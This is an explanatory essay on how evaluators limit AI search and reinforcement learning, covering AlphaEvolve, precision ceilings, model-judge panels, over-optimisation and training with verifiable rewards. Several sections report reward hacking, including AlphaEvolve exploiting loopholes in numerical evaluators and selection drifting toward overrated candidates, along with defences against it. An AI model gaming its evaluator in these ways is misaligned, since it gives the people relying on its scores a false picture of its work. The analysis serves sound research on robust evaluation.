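|---|---|---|
| What changes | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
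| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time per evaluation | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips at once |
| Benefit from larger models | None | Better results |

At 20 minutes each, evaluating a million candidates would take one processor 38 years. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve needs so few candidates that it can spend about 100 hours of computing on each, 300 times as much. At 100 hours each, a thousand evaluations would take one processor 11 years, and many processors can share the work, but a million would take more than 11,000 processor-years. As in Levin's bound, total computing time is the number of attempts multiplied by the time per check, so if a generator needs a thousandth of the attempts, each check can take a thousand times as long without increasing the total.

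The better models explain only part of this. AlphaEvolve also puts scores and background material in its prompts, and removing this context made the results worse. A version with only a small model also did worse on the matrix problem, so the quality of the generator mattered too.

Georgiev and colleagues tested when a better generator is worth its price. On an easy problem about functions, with a fast evaluator, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. The cheap model therefore cost less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder geometrical problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Making twice as many calls also means running twice as many evaluations, which hardly matters when each takes seconds. If each evaluation cost thousands of dollars, the expensive model would have been cheaper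 overall even on the easy problem.

When scoring takes almost no computation, it makes sense to test many candidates for each call to a language model. Calling the model takes far more computation than scoring one arrangement of points, so Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write search programs. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, in which it could try millions of arrangements without calling the model again.

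### Turning a goal into a number

Novikov and colleagues call automatic evaluation a key advantage of AlphaEvolve but also a limitation, because it rules out tasks that need manual experiments. Google now offers the system to customers, and Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* says, "If a person must judge a solution's quality manually, AlphaEvolve cannot search on it." The guide also recommends keeping each evaluation to about 10 minutes, running a quick check on every candidate and the full evaluation only on promising ones.

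Google suggests using human judgement indirectly. An expert picks the better candidate from each pair, and a statistical model fitted to those choices supplies the score. For a clinic's appointment system, doctors and patients could compare simulated weeks. People do this work once, at the start, instead of for every candidate. But the model is fitted only to the pairs those people saw, and a search will soon produce schedules unlike any of them. Google advises against using a language model's ratings directly as the score, because they are slow and noisy and a search quickly finds ways to exploit them.

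An evaluator that guides a search also has to grade wrong answers, which a pass-or-fail test does not do. One of the 67 problems is to find cylinders that all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the cylinders that touched, but a near miss would have scored no higher than a hopeless arrangement. They got better results with a score that was based on the distances between the cylinders and rose as the gaps closed.

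For software, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends similar partial credit, so that a program passing four tests out of five scores 0.8. This helps the search but weakens the evaluator. If speed also earns points, a fast program that fails one test may outscore a slower one that passes all five. Google's guide to choosing a target therefore recommends giving any incorrect program a failing score, however fast it is, but this removes some of the guidance that partial credit provides. The right choice for each problem depends on how hard it is to find any correct program.

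### Loopholes in numerical evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Co-author Terence Tao writes in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at this. One problem asked for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Such a check can accept a shape that is far from a solution, because corners placed almost on top of each other have nearly the same distance from any other corner. Exact arithmetic removes the loophole because the evaluator can then require the distances to be exactly equal.

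Other loopholes came from checking a finite number of points when a condition had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative. A computer can't test it at every point, so the evaluator tests a thousand, and the search finds a function that dips below zero between them. Testing more points shrinks the gaps but doesn't remove them. One remedy is to allow only step functions, which stay constant over each of a finite number of intervals. Testing one value per interval then checks the whole function, but the search can no longer consider smooth functions.

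Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists defences for programs in general. It advises users to run each program twice on the same input to catch results that depend on luck, and to be suspicious of one that finishes in microseconds, since it has probably stored the answer. It also advises them to keep the scoring code hidden from the language model and to test the highest-scoring programs on held-out data. These defences block known kinds of exploit, but none of them would reveal that a score measures the wrong thing.

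Kravatskiy and colleagues found a related failure when they tested the best program from an earlier system on a new problem size. The program had produced a good packing of 11 hexagons, but with 12 the hexagons overlapped. The original score was accurate for 11 hexagons but did not measure whether the program would work for other numbers. The overlap check was easy to run again, so they noticed the failure at once.

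Mathematicians have an advantage here because they can usually state exactly what counts as a solution, even if their first attempt at coding it has a gap. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three further problems, people still have to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics and prove that patterns in the tested cases hold in general.

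### What Lean settled about the Hirsch conjecture

Georgiev and colleagues sometimes automated that last step too. They looked for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in a geometry with a finite number of points. The size of this geometry depends on a prime number, and the evaluator averaged each construction's score over many large primes. A good score was therefore evidence only about those primes. In three dimensions, one AI system proved a formula for the size of a set, and another turned the proof into Lean code. In four dimensions, the proof involved much harder mathematics that the second system couldn't handle, so the researchers had to check the proof by hand.

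AI systems have since produced Lean proofs of far harder results. One concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. On a cube, you can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the number of edges needed is always at most the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which loosens the limit to any fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle it.

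On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof by one of its models. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts wrote that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. A specialist would once have needed to study all 57 pages of the proof before saying they believed the result.

AlphaEvolve's usual kind of evaluator could not have handled this problem. It would have had to build a polytope and measure the longest walk between corners, but the smallest polytope in the proof has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, according to an AI estimate that Huiberts quotes. No computer could write down its corners. Lean can check the result because it checks the reasoning about these polytopes, and that reasoning is short enough to write down.

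The Lean check required an exact statement, including definitions of a polytope, its sides and the distance between corners. Mathematicians had settled these definitions long before, and Kalai and others had posed the question. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) describes work on a different theorem, in which AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code while one researcher chose the questions and checked the main definitions and statements. Some comparisons in that paper also rely on earlier results that the Lean code assumes without proof, so a reader has to know which ones they are.

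People also have to work out what a theorem implies outside mathematics. The conjecture mattered partly because of the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. In its textbook form, the method moves along the edges of a polytope from corner to corner. The disproof shows that no version restricted to exact corners can always finish in polynomial time. But Huiberts points out that real software often shifts the constraints slightly instead of keeping to exact corners, and she and her colleagues had already proved that a simplex method that does this runs in polynomial time. The Lean certificate establishes that the proof is correct, but not that its result applies to real software.

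Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI did not disclose the computing time used for the result, the model's instructions or how much its researchers steered the work.

### When every check is expensive

Some evaluators are reliable but too slow or expensive to run on every candidate. A common solution is to give each candidate a quick, rough score and run the reliable evaluator only on those with promising scores. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, worked out how best to do this when the goal is to find one correct candidate at the lowest total cost.

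Suppose it costs \$1 to produce a candidate and \$10 to check it. A cheap scoring model gives one candidate in ten a high score, and half of those are correct, compared with 1% of the rest. Producing and checking every candidate costs \$11 each, and 5.9% are correct, so finding a correct one costs about \$186 on average. Checking only the high scorers lowers the average cost per candidate produced to \$2, and 5% of all candidates are both high-scoring and correct, so finding a correct one costs \$40 on average.

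In general, the best policy is to check a candidate when its chance of passing is above some threshold $\tau$, and otherwise to discard it and produce another. Let $h(R)$ be the chance that a candidate with rough score $R$ passes. If producing and scoring a candidate costs $c_g$ and checking it costs $c_v$, the threshold satisfies

$$c_v\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h(R)-\tau,\,0)\big] = \tau\,c_g,$$

and the average cost of finding a correct candidate is $c_v/\tau$. In the example $\tau$ is 25%, which gives \$10 / 0.25 = \$40. If the check cost \$10,000 instead, the best policy would cost about \$20,020. Nearly all of that pays for two checks, the average number needed when half the high scorers pass. Ranking can avoid checks on hopeless candidates, but the bill can never fall below the price of one check.

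Nobody normally knows $h$ in advance. Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm, ADAP, starts with a few candidates and checks those with the highest rough scores. If none passes, it adds more candidates, ranks all the unchecked ones and checks more of them, roughly doubling its budget as it goes. It stops as soon as a candidate passes. Unlike AlphaEvolve's staged tests, it never permanently rejects a candidate for a low rough score, so a correct one can still be checked later.

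ADAP's average cost is provably at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge of $h$, however hard the problem is, as long as a higher rough score never means a lower chance of passing. This is a worst-case bound, and ADAP did much better in experiments. The experiments compared it with fixed plans, which use the same number of candidates and checks for every problem. The lowest-cost fixed plan that always succeeded cost 2.9 times as much as ADAP on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming problems. With the same budget as ADAP, the best fixed plan succeeded in only 74% of mathematics trials and 88% of programming trials. Most of ADAP's advantage comes from stopping early on easy problems.

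The experiments were easier than many real tasks. They assumed that one check used ten times the resources of generating a candidate, though the checks only compared answers with known ones or ran hidden tests. They also excluded every problem for which the generator had produced no correct candidate, which removed 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. ADAP would have kept searching on those problems without success.

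The assumption that rough scores are linked to the real check matters even more. Without that link, the correct candidate could be anywhere in the pool, and the algorithm has to run real checks to find it. Dughmi and colleagues prove that if a check costs 1,000 times as much as a candidate, any method without the link can be forced to spend at least 250 times as much as one with advance information about where to look. The cost of an expensive evaluator therefore includes building a useful rough score.

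Drug development has all of these difficulties. Researchers evaluate compounds in stages, first in the laboratory and in animals, then in small trials for safety, and finally in larger trials that test whether the drug helps patients. The last stage can take years. If even the most promising drugs have a one-in-ten chance of passing it, finding one that works takes ten large trials on average, however many compounds a model can propose.

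Companies can run trials side by side, but a new candidate can't build on results that haven't arrived. AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication program took 15 rounds of edits. Those rounds would take two and a half hours with a 10-minute evaluation after each one, but 30 years with a two-year trial after each one.

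## How far can search go when the evaluator makes mistakes?

When an evaluator sometimes accepts wrong candidates, a longer search gives it more chances to do so. Extra attempts also make finding a right candidate more likely, so they help up to a point. That point depends on how hard the task is for the generator and how often the evaluator accepts wrong candidates or rejects right ones.

### The precision ceiling

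Suppose a language model gets a task right with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. The evaluator accepts right candidates with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. Each attempt then yields a right, accepted candidate with probability $a = tp$, and an accepted candidate, right or wrong, with probability $s = a + f(1-p)$.

A system that makes up to $N$ attempts and submits the first accepted candidate will submit something with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. Whatever it submits is right with probability $a/s$. Its chance of success is therefore

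$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the formula also holds for a system that makes all $N$ attempts and picks at random among the accepted candidates. As $N$ grows, success levels off at the *precision ceiling* $a/s$, the share of accepted candidates that are right, while *coverage*, the chance that at least one attempt is right, is $1-(1-p)^N$ and keeps rising towards 100%.

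Suppose an evaluator accepts 95% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 30% of the time, then $a$ is 0.285, $s$ is 0.355 and the ceiling is 80%. The search succeeds 28.5% of the time with one attempt, 71% with five and 79% with ten. Coverage after ten attempts is 97%, but further attempts can raise the success rate by only about one percentage point.

If the model is right 1% of the time, the same evaluator accepts about 10 right answers and 99 wrong ones out of 1,000 candidates, so the ceiling on accuracy falls to about 9%.

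| Chance that a candidate is right | Ceiling if the evaluator accepts 10% of wrong candidates | False-acceptance rate needed for a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 51% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |

The harder the task is for the generator, the better the evaluator must be. For hard tasks, the tolerable rate of false acceptance shrinks roughly in proportion to $p$. The evaluator must therefore be most accurate when the generator seldom succeeds, which is also when people have most reason to draw many candidates.

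False rejections do less damage in a long search. If the evaluator never accepts a wrong candidate, the success rate can approach 100% with enough attempts, even if the evaluator rejects most of the right ones. False rejections can matter more in a short search. Iyengar studied an agent that fixes bugs in real software, with a language model judging its fixes. With a single attempt, the agent solved 32.5% of tasks when it always submitted its fix, but 25.1% when it submitted only fixes the judge accepted.

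False acceptances, on the other hand, matter little if the search is short enough. Iyengar shows that they lower the chance of success by at most $N \times f$, where $N$ is the number of attempts and $f$ is the fraction of wrong candidates the evaluator accepts. If it accepts one wrong candidate in a thousand, the chance of success over ten attempts falls by at most one percentage point.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

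In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) estimated this ceiling for the language models of the time. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, with the few tests supplied for each exercise as the evaluator. They then used a much larger set of held-out tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct.

One exercise is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also rounded each number down, so 2.5 became 2. It passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

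Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For many of these models, programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. With those tests as the evaluator, no number of attempts would have let these models match that single attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted programs were more likely to be wrong if they came after many rejections. The language model solves easy tasks in the first few attempts, so a search that is still running is probably working on a hard one. They illustrate this with a simple mathematical model based on measurements of Llama 3.1 8B. Each attempt has an 87% chance of success on 58% of tasks and a 13% chance on the rest, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. Of the programs accepted at the first attempt, 16% are wrong,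 compared with 42% at the second and 58% at the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the search should stop after two attempts, even with unlimited compute.

In the actual data, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested. When the harm was small, some models benefited from many more attempts.

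Iyengar repeated the analysis but measured the share of *wrong* programs that the tests accept. Across 17 models on HumanEval, this share rose with ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This and the earlier result can both hold, because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model writes 100 right programs and 900 wrong ones, and the tests accept all the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Then 18 of the 118 accepted programs are wrong, or 15%. If a strong model writes 900 right programs and 100 wrong ones, and the tests accept all the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then only 30 of the 930 accepted programs are wrong, or 3%, even though the tests are much more likely to accept each wrong program.

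The false-acceptance rate therefore depends on both the evaluator and the generator, so a team that changes its model needs to measure it again. The team can also raise the pass mark if the evaluator gives a score, but a suite of pass-or-fail tests has no pass mark to adjust. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to compare wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's mistakes more often. Once Iyengar reset the pass mark so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, only 9 did, which is about what chance would predict.

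On most of the competition programming problems that Iyengar examined, the public tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many. An average false-acceptance rate can therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on any one task.

### Votes and panels

Many tasks have no tests. A simple substitute is majority voting, in which the system submits the generator's most frequent answer. Iyengar analyzed 10,000 published attempts by Llama 3 8B at each of 128 mathematics problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, reached 98%, while the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%.

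*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains why voting stops improving with more attempts. Suppose 30% of the attempts at a problem are right and 40% make the same sign error. A vote among three attempts might still pick the right answer, but a vote among a thousand will almost certainly pick the wrong one. With more attempts, voting picks the most common answer more reliably, so its success rate can't rise above the share of problems on which that answer is right.

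Another substitute is a panel of model judges. If each judge is right more often than not and they make their mistakes independently, a large enough panel is almost always right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. A panel of equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%.

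The judges tended to make the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would have predicted fewer than one. Even when they agreed unanimously, they were right only 91% of the time. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\phi$, then $k$ judges provide as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Here $\bar\phi$ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar but smaller loss, with ten judges worth about 3.5.

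Adding judges can even lower the precision ceiling. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the probabilities that a majority of $k$ judges accepts a right and a wrong candidate. Iyengar shows that moving from one judge to $k$ lowers the ceiling exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

that is, when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. This can happen because a majority vote amplifies whatever most judges already think. If a wrong answer fools each judge 75% of the time, a large panel will nearly always accept it, while one that fools each judge 5% of the time will nearly always fail.

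In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are of the first kind and 40% are of the second. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a very large panel accepts 60%. Suppose 40% of candidates are right and every judge accepts the same 90% of them, so a panel also accepts 90%. Replacing the single judge with the panel then lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%. But if each judge instead accepts any right answer 60% of the time, a very large panel will accept all of them. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel still accepts more wrong answers than a single judge does.

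Real judges can fall on either side of this line. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight model judges. Using nine judge calls instead of one lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems but barely changed overall success. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges shared fewer mistakes, and using nine calls instead of one raised success by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

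### When the top score is a mistake

Many systems have no pass mark and simply submit the candidate with the highest score. The evaluator's rarest errors then matter much more. Suppose that 30% of programs are right, 69% are wrong and score badly, and 1% are wrong but score higher than any right program, perhaps because they skip a slow check and the evaluator rewards speed. If the system picks at random among all programs above a sensible pass mark, its success levels off at 97%. If it picks the top score, it succeeds only when at least one program is right and none of the flawed fast ones turns up. The probability of this is

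$$0.99^N - 0.69^N,$$

which peaks at 88% with ten candidates and then falls to 37% with 100 and 5% with 300.

Iyengar proves that, in general, the success rate approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the very highest scores. This share can be higher or lower than the share of correct candidates among all those accepted. With at least two attempts, the bug-fixing agent did better by picking the top-scoring candidate than by using any of the pass marks tested.

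Researchers call a decline like the one in the example *over-optimisation*. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2023 using reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices between pairs. They let one fixed reward model stand in for people and trained other reward models on its choices. They then optimised answers to score highly on the trained models. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the true score, given by the fixed model, at first rose roughly with the square root of how far the optimised answers had moved from the original ones, and then stalled or fell.

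An imperfect score does not always produce a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an evaluator that gives every candidate ten points too many still ranks them correctly. Even random errors need only slow the search down. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, simulated a case in which true quality $G$ and the evaluator's score $P$ both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$. They can then write true quality as

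$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is noise unrelated to the score. Selecting for a high score leaves the noise at zero on average, so the expected gain in quality is $\rho$ times the gain in score. With a correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, selection achieved half the gain of a perfect evaluator. Quality kept rising with more candidates, but very slowly. Matching what a perfect evaluator achieves with 16 candidates took thousands.

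Quality falls with more search only if large errors are especially common among the highest scores. Reddy and Karmakar looked for this with small arithmetic programs built from steps such as "add 1" and "square". A program's true score came from running it to see how many of eight examples it got right. The imperfect evaluator scored programs only by which steps they contained and which were next to each other. Choosing among 2,048 programs by running them gave an average true score of 0.83. With the imperfect evaluator, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048.

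The collapse did not recur in a larger test with about 10 billion possible programs, though they had expected it to. Quality under the weak evaluator levelled off at about 0.19. Under a stronger evaluator that also didn't run the programs, quality was still rising at 4,096 candidates, but it fell further and further behind what a perfect evaluator would have achieved.

They also used two Claude models to judge ordinary Python programs without running them. When the weaker judge chose between 2 programs, its choices earned 84% of the score that perfect selection would have given, but only 73% when it chose among 32. The stronger judge's figure fell from 86% to 82%, which could be due to chance. Although nobody had asked the generator to fool the judges, on 13% of the problems where its programs varied in quality, the 32 attempts included one that the weaker judge scored at 0.8 or more but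 whose true score was 0.2 or less. Reddy and Karmakar told a model to write subtly wrong code, but most of the code it wrote was correct.

More data on people's preferences makes a reward model harder to over-optimise, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(K, \log M)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the original ones. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. If data is what limits the gain, doubling it means raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely.

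One remedy is to stop making selection stricter before true quality falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes stricter, so it has at most one peak. Finding that peak requires some measurements of true quality. A system can also choose at random, giving higher-scoring candidates better odds, so that a single overrated candidate doesn't decide the outcome. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this with models that control robots, which had chosen actions with increasingly overoptimistic scores as the pool of candidates grew. Random selection helped modestly, and the best setting depended on the kind of error.

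### Combining weak evaluators

Combining imperfect evaluators well can recover much of the accuracy that majority voting loses. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined 33 reward models and model judges in a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. On average, majority voting was right on 72.2% of questions and Weaver on 87.7%. A perfect evaluator would have been right on 91.9%, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 100, so Weaver closed almost four-fifths of the gap between voting and a perfect evaluator.

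It works in four steps:

1. Turn each evaluator's scores into yes-or-no votes.
2. Discard evaluators whose votes carry little information, such as those that accept nearly everything.
3. Estimate how accurate each remaining evaluator is from how often it agrees with the others.
4. Combine the votes, giving more weight to the more accurate evaluators, and submit the answer most likely to be right.

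The third step removes the need for a large set of labelled answers. If evaluators make their mistakes independently, two accurate ones will agree more often than two poor ones, so we can work out how accurate each one is from how often it agrees with the others. But Kohli found that real evaluators share mistakes, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that this is why adding more of them brings smaller and smaller gains.

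Kohli also tried weighted votes, which recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The difference may be that Kohli's nine judges were about equally accurate, with error rates between 28% and 36%, which leaves little to gain from weighting. Weaver's evaluators varied much more, with the best choosing a right answer up to 37.5 percentage points more often than the worst.

Weaver still needs some labelled answers to estimate how often the generator is right and to set the pass marks. In one comparison, it scored 79.0% with a standard pass mark for every evaluator, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%. Further labels made no difference. The labelled questions came from the test sets, so these figures don't show how well the settings would work on a new kind of question.

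Weaver also takes a lot of compute, since scoring 100 answers with 33 evaluators requires 3,300 evaluations per question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to predict Weaver's combined scores, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute.

Much more of the gap remained with smaller models. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and evaluators of at most that size, Weaver raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 70.0%, while coverage was 97.4%. Coverage probably overstates what a perfect evaluator could achieve here, because three of the four sets are multiple-choice and a model that varies its guesses will often pick the right letter at least once in 100 attempts. The result still fits the precision ceiling, because the generator was right less often and the evaluators were weaker.

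Iyengar retested Weaver's published scores on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time. On GPQA it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than an answer chosen with a single call to a model judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of these questions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a combination that works well on one set of questions can do badly on another.

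Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small labelled sample to decide how many candidates to draw, which models to draw them from and how many judge calls to make. On new tasks, its success rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. The sample has to resemble the tasks and generators used later.

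Somebody also has to know which answers in the sample are right. This is easy for mathematics problems with published solutions, but could take months of trials for an appointment system. Showing that errors are rare takes many labels. To be 95% confident that an evaluator accepts fewer than one wrong candidate in a thousand, a team would need to see it reject about 3,000 wrong candidates in a row.

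## What does reinforcement learning need from an evaluator, and do its gains carry over to tasks without one?

A search needs an evaluator for every problem it works on, but training needs one only for the practice problems. People can then use the trained model on problems that nobody can check. Training could therefore work even where answers are hard to evaluate, as long as the practice problems have a good evaluator and the skills learned on them carry over.

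### Learning from checked attempts

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, an automatic check supplies the reward. In mathematics the check usually compares the final answer with an answer key, and in programming it runs a test suite. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the cycle in four steps:

1. Have the model make several attempts at the same problem.
2. Check each attempt and give it a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
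3. Subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divide the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.
4. Adjust the model so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its weight is +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

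Training gives every step of an attempt the same weight, so if a model reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out, those errors become more likely too.

### Wei's verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. For him, a task is easy to check when it has five properties:

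- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

The first property makes it possible to write an evaluator, the next two let it run with few resources, and the fourth makes it reliable. The fifth is an additional requirement, because even a perfectly reliable evaluator can give every wrong answer the same score.

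Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does the same for a programming problem. If a mathematician spends two hours solving a problem to make its answer key and the model then attempts the problem 10,000 times, that is less than a second of human work per attempt.

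*Rethinking Verifiability* calls such an answer key "privileged information" because it is available during training but not when the model is used later. Without the key, checking an answer to a competition problem can be almost as hard as solving the problem, so a task that is easy to check during training can be hard to check afterward.

Wei overstates how easy one of his examples is to check. He writes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but that any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. A layperson can see that a photo appears on the page, but not whether strangers can read their private messages or whether the site could handle a million visitors at once.

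### When no attempt succeeds

Factoring large numbers has the first four of Wei's properties, because multiplying the proposed primes checks the answer quickly and perfectly. Some cryptographic systems rely on 617-digit numbers that are each the product of two primes. There are more than $10^{305}$ primes of the right size, so a model that guesses will almost certainly fail every time, and training won't change it because every reward will be zero.

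Scoring guesses by how close their product is to the target wouldn't help. The factors of 91 are 7 and 13. The guess 9 × 10 gives 90, only 1 off, but neither 9 nor 10 is a factor. Almost any number can be multiplied by another to get close to the target, so a close product doesn't help identify the factors. Practising on small numbers might teach a model to try every possible divisor in turn, which works for 91 but would take longer than the age of the universe for a 617-digit number.

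Wei's law covers only solvable tasks, and nobody knows whether an ordinary computer can factor such numbers in a reasonable time. Factoring therefore doesn't refute the law, but it shows that a fast and perfect check is not enough to predict that training will work. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks lack a graded score and suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems, which works only if the model passes some of them.

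The same problem can occur in much more ordinary tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model and every attempt failed. Learning is still slow when success is possible but rare. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and makes 16 attempts at each problem, only about one group of 16 in every 63 contains a success.

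*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a route-finding puzzle. Ten paths of ten points each lead out from the centre of a network, and the model has to find the one that ends at a given point. It never did. Four training methods all failed, including three designed to reward useful steps or encourage more varied attempts. The methods that reward individual steps score each one by whether it makes eventual success more likely, and because no attempt ever succeeded, they had no basis for scoring one step above another.

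Mixing in easier puzzles, with five paths of five points, solved the problem without any change to the training method. Other easy puzzles didn't help. With two paths of five points, the model learned to explore two paths and then give an answer. With five paths of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. Someone training a model on a hard task may therefore need easier versions that call for the same method, and must know the task well enough to choose them.

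Partial credit can also get learning started. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles from a factory-building game, rewritten in a programming language that no model had seen. In one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only programs that passed every test taught it nothing. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 training steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

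Sun and colleagues succeeded by first giving partial credit and then rewarding only complete success. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Partial credit had made complete solutions just common enough for the stricter reward to reinforce them.

Rad and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens solutions a model already produces occasionally but can't create ones it never produces. But Sun and colleagues' model did acquire a skill that hadn't appeared in 128 attempts, though only because the evaluator gave slightly better programs higher scores than bad ones. No such score is known for factoring.

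### Random errors

Training can tolerate surprisingly many errors if they are random. Suppose an evaluator rewards right answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, whatever they contain. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)p.$$

If $t$ is larger than $f$, the model can increase its average reward only by being right more often. The evaluator's errors multiply the learning signal by $t-f$, which makes it smaller but doesn't change its direction.

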